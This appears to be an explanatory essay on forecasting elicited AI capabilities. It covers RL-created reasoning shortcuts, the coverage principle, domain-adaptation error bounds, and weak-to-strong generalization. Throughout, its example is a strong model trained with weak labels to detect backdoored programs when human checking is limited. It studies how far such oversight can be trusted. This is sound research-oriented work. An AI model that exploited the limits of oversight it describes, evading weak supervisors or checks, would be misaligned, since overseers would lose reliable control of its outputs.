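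The most detailed study of how this happens is *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They pretrained a small model on a puzzle in which it rewrites strings one step at a time, for example by replacing "dff" with "b". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single symbol. The model had only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems step by step.

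With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level, 1 of 16 at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that combine rules into a single step. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could replace "bae" with "a" directly. The shortcuts became more common than ordinary steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a short pilot would have missed them.

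Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, a general language model. They taught it to simplify logic circuits one element at a time, using made-up symbols, then applied reinforcement learning. They tested it on four levels of problems that were too long to solve one element at a time, with 40 problems at each level. Within 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels. The starting model rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts.

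These results partly depend on the length limit. Given more room to write, the starting models might have solved many of the problems with ordinary steps, so training created a shorter procedure. Still, a forecaster who concluded from zero successes in 1,024 attempts that training would fail would have been wrong.

When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of reducing steps in pretraining the same but made fewer of them consecutive, the shortcuts didn't develop properly. Counting how often a step occurs in the pretraining data could therefore be falsely reassuring.

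Other studies suggest limits to what training can build. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised to more numbers and to expressions with new structures, but some deeply nested structures stayed difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that need a qualitatively different strategy from those in training, and accuracy remained near zero in most settings. It also found no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials, even though training on individual skills generally worked well.

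Scale may help reinforcement learning widen the range of problems a model can solve. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model. They describe an early phase in which this range grew, followed by a long phase in which the model became more reliable within it. If this pattern is general, the two sides of the dispute may partly have been looking at different stages of training.

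The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning can teach procedures that the base model almost never produces, but that it needs to build them from steps the base model can already do some of the time. A forecaster who finds no correct answers should therefore test the steps separately. Suppose a task has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 3,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts will probably include no successes. If training raises each step to 60%, the model will complete the task 8% of the time, which would look like a new ability even though the model only became moderately better at familiar steps.

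### The coverage principle

Base-model coverage is the probability that the base model gives to correct answers. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why coverage can predict success after further training better than the model's average loss does.

They compare the model with the distribution that produced its training data. For a response drawn from that distribution, let

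r = probability under the data distribution / probability under the model

Their coverage profile at N is the share of such responses for which r is at least N. Lower is better, because a low value means the model gives most good responses enough probability to appear within about N attempts. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed.

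Average loss, apart from a constant, is the average of ln r. This can hide the cases that matter. Suppose every question has one good response, and compare two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the good response | 5% on every question | 100% on nine questions in ten, one in a billion on the tenth |
| Average loss | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Pass@1 | 5% | 90% |
| Pass@100 | 99.4% | 90% |

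Model B has the lower loss and is much better on a single attempt. But model A is the better starting point for any method that can use 100 attempts, because it has a realistic chance of solving each question.

Loss is even less informative for long answers, because small errors add up. An excess of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens. The general bound that links the two quantities is

coverage profile at N ≤ excess loss / (ln N − 1)

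With N = 1,000 and a total excess loss of 2, the model leaves at most 34% of responses uncovered. With an excess loss of 10, the bound is above 100%, so it is uninformative. The main theorem shows that next-token prediction can still produce good coverage, with a guarantee that does not depend directly on answer length. In a graph-reasoning experiment, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that coverage sometimes got worse while loss kept improving, and that coverage predicted pass@N better than loss did when N was large. A forecaster choosing between checkpoints should therefore not automatically pick the one with the lowest loss.

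The theory assumes that the pretraining distribution contains good responses to the task with reasonable probability. The forecaster doesn't know whether this holds for a task unlike the pretraining data. The theory also assumes that questions come from the same distribution in pretraining and in later use, and most of the results assume that the model class can represent the data distribution exactly.

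Nobody can calculate a real model's coverage profile directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind its training data. The obvious substitute is to sample answers and check them. The proofs cover best-of-N sampling, but Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear. The experiments with shortcuts suggest that those conditions may be weaker than the ones for best-of-N sampling, since training succeeded on problems that the base model had failed in all 1,024 attempts.

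### Proofs of open problems

In autumn 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, so no training text could have contained the proofs. One was the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 and which limits how strongly waves can stay focused over time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension. According to Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and the next day had a version in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

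OpenAI's system also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Yang notes that hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis as a premise. The prevailing view in the system's training data was that the hypothesis is true, so the system can't have been repeating that view.

These results show that a model can reach conclusions far beyond those in its training text, but not that it can do so on every kind of unfamiliar task. The proofs belong to fields with large literatures, and the rules for a valid proof are fixed and familiar. In that respect, the proofs are closer to new combinations of known methods than to tasks with an unfamiliar rule, although the combinations can include original constructions. The results also don't establish whether reinforcement learning creates abilities, since that would require knowing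 how often the base model produced the crucial steps before that training.

The checker makes even a very small chance of success usable. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct proof, a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and Lean can identify it. Without a checker, someone would have to look for a correct proof among a million candidates.

The rarer correct answers are, the more accurate the judge has to be, so a judge that makes few mistakes may still not be enough. Suppose p is 0.002 and the judge accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it will accept about 2 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, so five in six accepted answers will be wrong. If p is one in a million, a million attempts will yield about one correct answer and 10,000 wrong ones that the judge accepts. Training on the accepted answers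 would then mostly reinforce mistakes.

OpenAI's releases show the difference a checker makes. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results from an internal model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of 103 groups of these results, marks those with a Lean proof and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere in overall shape but not in smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such space, while the accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out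 that people also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

Checking only the final answer is less reliable than checking each step. In the string-rewriting experiments, Abdulsalam and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own successful solutions, and it copied the invalid steps along with the valid ones. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers raised accuracy on their longest problems by 4 to 5 percentage points.

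Many alignment tasks have no automatic checker like Lean. For example, no program can reliably decide whether a proposed action endangers people, so the forecaster would need experts to read the model's answers and reasoning. Experts might be able to read a few hundred answers, which is enough to detect an ability that appears once in 50 attempts but not one that appears once in a million.

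## What domain-adaptation bounds can and cannot tell the forecaster

When nobody can check a model's answers on the cases that matter, a forecaster has to extrapolate from cases people can check. Domain adaptation is the study of when a predictor learned on one distribution of examples (the source) works on another (the target). A standard example is a spam filter trained on one person's email and used on someone else's. Its main theoretical results are upper bounds on the target error, and a forecaster can estimate parts of these bounds without target labels.

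### The bound and its terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound. It covers yes/no tasks and any classifier h from a chosen class H, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- The source error and target error are the shares of source and target examples that h gets wrong.
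- d(S, T) is the HΔH-divergence between the source S and the target T. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares that any pair in H produces, so it lies between 0 and 2.
- λ is the combined error of the best single predictor for both domains. It is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in H achieves.

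Suppose a model learns to spot backdoors in short programs and then has to judge long ones. The rules "contains a backdoor" and "contains a backdoor that a reviewer would notice" might fit the short programs equally well. They rarely disagree on short programs but often do on long ones, so the divergence is large if H contains both. But λ is small, because the first rule is right in both domains.

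The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the best single predictor.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½ d(S, T).
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

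Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

Computing the divergence exactly is intractable because it means searching over all pairs of classifiers in H, as *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) notes. A forecaster can instead reuse the earlier method of training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) converts this domain classifier's error e on new examples into a distance:

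proxy distance = 2(1 − 2e)

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake.

Suppose the model's source error is 0.08 and the domain classifier's error, e, is 0.10. The proxy distance is 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6, and the bound is 0.08 + 0.8 + λ, or 0.88 + λ. The bound is uninformative for a two-way task, where guessing gives an error of 0.5. The table shows how the bound changes with e when the source error stays at 0.08.

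| Error of the domain classifier | Proxy distance | Bound on target error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 + λ |
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.28 + λ |
| 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.50 + λ |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.88 + λ |
| 0 | 2 | 1.08 + λ |

Even if λ were zero, the bound would guarantee lower error than guessing only if the domain classifier were wrong more than 29% of the time. That condition is hard to meet because the classifier can separate the two sets using even a trivial difference in layout.

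The proxy is also only a lower bound on the divergence, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge, whereas the theorem requires an upper bound. A better domain classifier, or one from a richer class, might separate the domains more accurately. So the figures in the table would not be guarantees even if λ were known.

With finite samples, the theorem adds a further term:

4 × √[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

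Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class H is. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews, this term alone is about 9.7, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. They left the term out of their calculations and did not treat the results as numerical estimates of the error.

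The proxy did better at ranking sources. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues ran an earlier version of the experiment, training classifiers on reviews of other products to tell positive from negative and testing them on clothing reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance from clothing was 0.336 for kitchen appliances, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books. Error rose with distance. This case was favourable because words of praise mean much the same whatever the product, so λ is probably small for every source.

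The ranking can fail when the representation changes. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) reports good transfer on a spam dataset and a news dataset, although its method increased the proxy distance on the spam data and reduced it on the news data. A forecaster should therefore compare distances only within one representation.

### Two shifts in elicitation

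Elicitation involves two shifts, one from the pretraining data to the task and one from the weakly labelled training examples to the cases of interest. The bound fits the second better. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) defines domain adaptation as a setting where the task stays the same and source labels are plentiful. Pretraining text has no labels for whether a program contains a backdoor, so there is no source error to put into the formula, and the distance between pretraining text and the task's inputs can't bound the error on the task by itself.

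In the backdoor example, the source would be the short programs that the weak supervisor labels, and the target would be the long ones. The bound uses the student's error against the correct answers, but the training labels contain mistakes. If the student disagrees with its supervisor on 5% of the short programs and the supervisor is wrong on 20%, the student's source error could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, depending on whether it corrected mistakes or added new ones. A forecaster who doesn't know which has to use 25% as the source error in the bound.

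This worst case is never lower than the supervisor's source error, so the calculation cannot show that the student outperforms its supervisor. Showing this requires bounds designed for weak supervision, which make assumptions about how the student corrects mistakes.

The weak supervisor could label the long programs instead, since it can produce an answer for any input. The training inputs would then match the target inputs, so the divergence would be zero. But λ would now depend on how often the weak labels differ from the correct answers, because no classifier can match both where they differ. If the supervisor is wrong on 30% of the long programs, λ is at least 0.30.

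The two choices illustrate the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift. Training on short programs with correct labels and testing on long ones is covariate shift, because the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. Training on the supervisor's labels for long programs and testing against the correct answers is concept shift, because the rule linking inputs to answers changes. A domain classifier uses only the inputs, so it can't detect concept shift.

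### Why λ stays unknown

Estimating λ requires target labels, because one of its two terms is an error on the target. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible for product reviews because a single classifier can probably tell praise from criticism for every product. We have no similar reason to expect a small λ on an unfamiliar alignment task. Assuming one there means assuming that a single rule available to the model is right both where people can check the answers and where they can't.

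A few target labels are more useful for testing the student than for estimating λ. With 200 correctly labelled programs, a forecaster could measure a 20% error rate to within about 6 percentage points, without any theory of how the domains relate.

A source can be useful even when λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues give the example of a target whose correct answers are always the opposite of the source's. A source-trained classifier would do very badly on the target, and no single classifier would fit both domains, so λ is large. But a handful of target labels would be enough to detect the reversal, and flipping the classifier's answers would fix it. The equivalent case in elicitation is a model that already computes the right feature and needs only a small correction in how it uses it.

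### When the distance misleads

A classifier can fail completely on the target even when the divergence between source and target is small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, construct an example from evenly spaced points on a line. Suppose there are 2,000 points, with the odd-numbered ones as the source and the even-numbered ones as the target. The correct answer is "no" for every source point and "yes" for every target point. H contains classifiers that answer "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it.

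Two such classifiers disagree only on the points between their cut-offs. Any stretch of the line contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other, so the divergence is only about 0.002. But a classifier trained on the source answers "no" everywhere and gets every target point wrong. This failure is reflected in λ, which is 1. The example also satisfies the definition of covariate shift, because no point occurs in both domains and so none has two different answers.

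A classifier can also succeed perfectly on the target when divergence is large. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "no" from 0.85 to 0.95 and "yes" elsewhere. The target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1. The best source classifier has its cut-off at 0.85, so it has a source error of 5% and answers "no" to every target input. The table shows two possibilities for the correct target answers.

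| Correct target answers | Half the divergence | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All "no" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| All "yes" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1 |

The forecaster would see the same labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs in both cases, so no analysis of that data could distinguish perfect success from total failure. The bound is also nearly the same in both cases. A large upper bound therefore allows for failure in the worst case but doesn't predict it.

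A common remedy is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Here those are the examples above 0.95, whose correct answer is "yes". Reweighting turns total failure into success if the target answers are also "yes", but turns success into total failure if they are "no".

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* proves that this problem holds more generally. If a learner has no target labels and only one of the divergence and λ is small, then for any algorithm there is a task on which its target error is at least 50% with probability at least one half, even under covariate shift. The proof constructs two possible target rules that agree with all the source data but disagree on every target input. Any predictor's target errors under the two rules add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Training on the source works when the divergence and λ are both small.

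Training the model to represent both domains alike reduces the divergence but doesn't guarantee a small target error. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the representations match and the source error is small, but the target error is large. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) explains that matching the representations is harmful when the mix of correct answers differs between domains. Suppose half the training programs contain backdoors but only 1% of the target programs do, and a backdoor classifier is perfect on the source and has the same distribution of representations in both domains. A domain classifier would measure a distance of zero, but the backdoor classifier will flag half the target programs, so at least 49% of its answers on them will be wrong.

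### Overlap and effective sample size

Covariate shift is easier to handle if the source and target overlap, meaning that every kind of target input also occurs in the source. The forecaster can then weight each source example by

w(x) = probability of x in the target / probability of x in the source

With exact weights, the weighted source error equals the target error on average. The domain classifier can estimate the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of examples from each domain and gives an example a 90% chance of coming from the target, that example's weight is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

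The estimate becomes unreliable when a few examples carry most of the weight. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, measure this with the effective sample size, here written as a share of the n source examples:

effective share = (sum of weights)² / (n × sum of squared weights)

Suppose 1% of 1,000 training programs are long but 90% of the target programs are. Each of the 10 long programs gets a weight of 90 and each short one a weight of about 0.1. The effective share is 1.2%, so the 1,000 examples count as about 12. If 25% of the training programs were long, the effective share would be about 31%.

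Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that adding features cannot increase the effective share in the large-sample limit. This makes weighting difficult for language models, whose representations may have thousands of dimensions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that overlap becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows, often because of details that distinguish the domains but are irrelevant to the answer. Removing these details could help, but the forecaster would have to know which are irrelevant on the target.

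Overlap is particularly doubtful when people train a model on cases they can judge and use it on cases they can't. If every target program is too long for a reviewer to understand, weighting can't make the reviewable programs representative of the target programs. The forecaster then has to assume that the rule extends beyond the training range, which the data can't confirm.

### Are the bounds informative for neural networks?

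Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 bounds and found that none of the papers that introduced them had calculated the full bound. All but three bounds contained a term that could not be estimated from the available data, even assuming covariate shift and overlap. Many of those terms were λ or a variant of it.

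They then calculated four bounds under favourable conditions on two tasks, classifying handwritten digits and identifying chest X-rays with no disease finding. They built the source and target by mixing datasets in different proportions, which guaranteed overlap, and assumed that the weights were exactly known. All four bounds were still above 1 when calculated in the standard way.

The main reason was the flexibility of neural networks rather than the distance between the domains. These bounds include a penalty for how far the network's trained weights are from a starting point chosen independently of the data used to evaluate the bound. Training moves the weights far from a random starting point, so the penalty is large. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced it by training the network briefly on part of the source data and using the result as the starting point. They then trained it further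 on all the source data and calculated the bound on the part they had not used in the brief training.

Some bounds then became informative. The tightest bound required target labels, but one based on weighting the source examples was nearly as tight without them. The bounds were still poor guides to when to stop training, because they generally weren't lowest when the target error was lowest. Their success also depended on overlap, which a forecaster often can't assume.

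Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get tighter results by bounding the error of one trained classifier rather than every classifier in H. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. Apart from a sampling term, their bound is

target error ≤ source error + disagreement with critic on target − disagreement with critic on source

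If the source error is 0.08 and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 25% of target inputs and 3% of source inputs, the bound is 0.30. The older bound could be close to 1 for the same classifier, because a domain classifier might distinguish source from target inputs using details irrelevant to the task.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on shifts from 11 image datasets. When the critic used the classifier's output scores, the bound held for 98.9% of the shifts, excluding networks trained to make the domains look alike. On average, it was 15 percentage points from the true error. Four existing methods for predicting target error were closer, at 7 to 11 points on average, but their predictions were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. Their underestimates also grew as the true error rose.

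Instead of using λ, the new bound assumes that the correct rule does not produce a larger gap in disagreement than the critic finds. Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critic to linear classifiers on the network's features or outputs, and the assumption proved reasonable for familiar image tasks. It is harder to justify for an unfamiliar alignment task. If the correct rule depends on something the features barely capture, a linear critic may miss the relevant mistakes, and the bound will be too low. The assumption was also less reliable for networks trained to make the domains look alike, where the bound held for only 75% of shifts.

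### Measuring covariate and concept shift together

Separating a change in the inputs from a change in the rule would help explain why a transfer failed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that older definitions of concept shift don't work when the source and target inputs don't overlap. Those definitions compare the source rule with the target rule on the same inputs, but the source data doesn't determine the source rule's answer for inputs that never occur there.

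Chen and Xia instead match source inputs to nearby target inputs, using a method called optimal transport that makes the total distance between matched inputs as small as possible, with a small smoothing term. The covariate shift is essentially the average distance between matched inputs. The concept shift is the average difference between their label distributions. Their bound is

target error ≤ source error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift

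The factor a depends on how quickly the model's loss can change as the input changes, and b on how quickly it can change as the label changes. Suppose the source error is 0.08, a is 0.5, b is 1, the covariate shift is 0.2 and the concept shift is 0.15. The bound is then 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.33, and concept shift accounts for more of the increase than covariate shift.

They tested the method on data from a contest to predict the temperature stability of enzymes. They trained a network on 60 enzyme families and calculated a bound for each of 120 others. The bounds generally lay just above the measured errors, and a large concept shift accounted for the failure to generalise across families. On a set of pictures in different artistic styles, the bounds were looser but still followed the trend in the error.

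The method replaces λ with a measurable quantity, but it requires labelled examples from both domains. A forecaster with those labels could measure the target error directly, so the method is mainly useful for diagnosis. For example, it could show whether past failures on tasks with known answers came mostly from unfamiliar inputs or from a changed rule. It can't measure concept shift on a new task that nobody can label.

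### Using a bound in a forecast

A vacuous bound should not change a forecast based on other evidence. An upper bound of 0.88 + λ on error is compatible with perfect performance, so it does not imply an 88% error rate and is not a reason to expect failure.

A low proxy distance supports a conditional forecast. Suppose the source error is 0.08 and the domain classifier is wrong 45% of the time, which makes the estimated bound 0.18 + λ. If the forecaster thinks one rule fits both domains with a combined error of at most 0.05, it is reasonable to forecast an error of up to about 0.23. The forecaster should report the assumption about λ with this figure and warn that the proxy may underestimate the divergence. Readers who doubt that one rule fits both domains can then reject the figure without disputing the measurements.

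Distances can also help choose between training sets for the same target. If a domain classifier is wrong 30% of the time when telling one set of programs from the target, and 2% of the time with another, the first set is the better choice, provided that the labels are equally good and the same rule applies to both. The target programs that the classifier most confidently separates from the training set are also good candidates for scarce expert labels, because the training set provides the least evidence about them.

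## When a strong model corrects its weak supervisor's errors

Theories built for weak supervision, unlike the classical domain-adaptation bound, can guarantee that a student outperforms its supervisor if certain assumptions hold about where the two disagree.

### Why some errors are hard to copy

Suppose a weak supervisor labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". It labels "a horrible waste of two hours" correctly but gets "an incredible waste of two hours" wrong. A student can copy that mistake only by giving opposite answers to two nearly identical sentences. If the student's representation places them close together, and most nearby sentences have correct labels, the easiest way to fit the labels is to get both right.

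Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) use a rule like this in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to show that the outcome depends on the student. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It then reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and can only guess when a review contains neither word. A linear classifier can do better if it uses the representation from SentenceBERT, a network that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

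### The expansion condition

Lang and colleagues turn this intuition into a condition on examples that share the same correct answer, such as programs that all contain backdoors. It uses four quantities:

- The neighbourhood of an example is the set of examples that count as similar to it. These could be its paraphrases, or everything within some distance of it in a model's representation.
- The supervisor's error α is the share of the examples that it labels wrongly.
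- The expansion constant c measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones. Any large enough set containing a share u of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among more than c × u of the mislabelled ones.
- A student is robust at an example if it gives that example and all its neighbours the same answer.

Suppose the supervisor catches 800 of 1,000 backdoored programs and misses 200. If c is 0.8, any 400 of the programs it caught must have more than 80 neighbours among the 200 it missed. The condition only has to hold for sets that some available student would classify correctly and robustly.

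A fully robust student that is right about a share u of the correctly labelled programs is also right about their neighbours. It must therefore be right about at least c × u of the mislabelled programs, where it disagrees with the weak labels. It can't match the correct labels and also copy all the mistakes. If d is the share of all examples on which it disagrees with the weak labels, then

true error ≤ (d + α − 2αc′) / (1 − 2αc′), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

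The table shows the worst case that this allows when α and d are both 0.2.

| Out of 1,000 backdoored programs | c = 0.8 | c = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student right, of the 800 labelled correctly | 750 | 667 |
| Student right, of the 200 labelled wrongly | 150 | 67 |
| Disagreements with the weak labels | 200 | 200 |
| Student's mistakes | 100 | 267 |
| Bound on true error | 0.10 | 0.27 |

With c = 0.8, the student is guaranteed to make at most half as many mistakes as its supervisor. With c = 0.4, the bound is above the supervisor's own error of 0.20, so the student might still outperform its supervisor but isn't guaranteed to. The bound equals the supervisor's error when c is about 0.57. Lang and colleagues also give a simpler but looser bound, d + α(1 − 1.5c), which is 0.16 for c = 0.8 and 0.28 for c = 0.4.

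Fitting the weak labels more closely helps a robust student. With c = 0.8, the lowest disagreement it can reach with the weak labels is 16%, and its error is then at most 4%. A student that isn't robust can reduce its disagreement further by memorising the supervisor's mistakes.

Full robustness is unrealistic for a neural network. If the student lacks it on 10% of the examples, the bound of 0.10 rises to 0.15. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give the same prediction on most of an example's neighbours rather than all, but it requires a stronger form of expansion that doesn't depend on a few rare connections.

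### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor was the "incredible" and "horrible" rule, and the student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| Correct answer | Expansion c | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Bound | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
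| Positive | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The student corrected many of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. On positive reviews, its error came close to the bound. But this is one dataset with two classes, and the bounds match the formula for a fully robust student, so they are guaranteed to hold only if this student was fully robust.

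The theory also covers examples that the supervisor doesn't label, which matters when people can judge only some cases. It requires these examples to have enough neighbours among the labelled ones. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, below the theory's bounds of 37% and 33%.

Measuring c took more information than a forecaster would normally have. Lang and colleagues needed the correct labels to know which reviews the rule had mislabelled. They also used a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 as a source of neighbours. Finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so they trained the classifier on many different samples and took the lowest value they found, which could be higher than the true c.

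### Why expansion is uncertain on unfamiliar tasks

High expansion is useful only if the student is robust across the same neighbourhoods, and that robustness depends on the student's representation. Suppose the supervisor misses backdoors in programs with innocent function names. The student can correct these mistakes if its representation groups programs by how they handle passwords, because the missed programs will then sit near others that the supervisor caught. If it groups programs by function name instead, the missed programs will sit among harmless ones, and the student will probably label them harmless too.

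A forecaster can't solve this problem by widening the neighbourhoods. Doing so raises c, because more examples become neighbours, but it also requires the student to give the same answer to less similar examples.

Pretraining on film reviews and other opinionated text encourages a model to represent praise and criticism distinctly. It may not have done anything similar for an unfamiliar task. The supervisor's mistakes may also cluster together. If the supervisor misses every backdoor hidden in an imported library, the programs with those backdoors may have no correctly labelled neighbours. In that case c would be zero, and the bound in the example above would be 0.40.

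### Overlap density

The expansion condition doesn't specify which training examples connect the supervisor's successes to its failures. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, suggest that these examples have both easy features, which the weak model can use, and hard features, which only the strong model can use. A dataset's overlap density is its share of such examples.

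In the backdoor example, the overlap examples are the programs with both a suspicious name and suspicious password handling. Programs with only the hard feature get unreliable labels, while those with only the easy feature contain nothing new for the student to learn. A dataset of 10,000 programs with an overlap density of 3% therefore gives the student about 300 useful examples of the hard feature. Shin and colleagues prove a version of the expansion bound that requires correctly labelled overlap examples to have neighbours among the mislabelled hard examples.

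They also propose a way to find overlap examples without correct labels:

1. Run the weak model and set aside the examples on which it has low confidence. These probably have only hard features.
2. Compare each remaining example with the ones set aside, using the cosine similarity of their activations. Those with high similarity to any of them probably have both kinds of feature.

An algorithm sets both thresholds by detecting abrupt changes in the sorted scores. The method relies on the weak model having low confidence where it lacks the relevant features. If a backdoored program has a reassuring name, the weak model may be confidently wrong, in which case the method will not classify the program as a hard case.

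In their main test, Shin and colleagues used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion on 19 language datasets. They trained linear classifiers on the models' activations and varied the proportion of detected overlap examples in the student's training data from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with this proportion, but on some datasets it did worse than its supervisor, on others it did about as well or slightly better, and on the rest it approached the strong ceiling. The patterns were similar on nine datasets where hand-written labelling rules replaced the weak model.

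Part of this improvement may have come from cleaner labels, because replacing other examples with overlap examples also removes hard examples that the supervisor often gets wrong. Shin and colleagues avoided this problem in a simulation by keeping 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples in the training set while adding overlap examples five at a time. Most of the student's gain over its supervisor was on hard-only examples, as the explanation predicts. On easy-only examples, the student started worse than the supervisor and caught up as the overlap grew.

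Overlap density can also guide the choice of training data. One procedure sampled from two sources, with overlap densities of 0.9 and 0.1, and drew increasingly from the one whose density seemed higher. Averaged over 20 runs, this produced better students than random sampling on Amazon reviews and on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues. Shin and colleagues don't expect it to help on every dataset, since some contain few overlap examples and detecting them can be noisy.

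### Does disagreement measure the gain?

For tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting how soluble a molecule is, the gain can be tied directly to the disagreement between student and supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain assumptions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

All three quantities are average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.08.

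The proof is geometric, with each possible predictor represented as a point. The student can reach only the predictors that its representation supports, and training takes it to the one closest to the supervisor. If the reachable set contains the correct rule and is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct rule meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct rule is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them. The set is convex if fine-tuning adjusts only a final linear layer.

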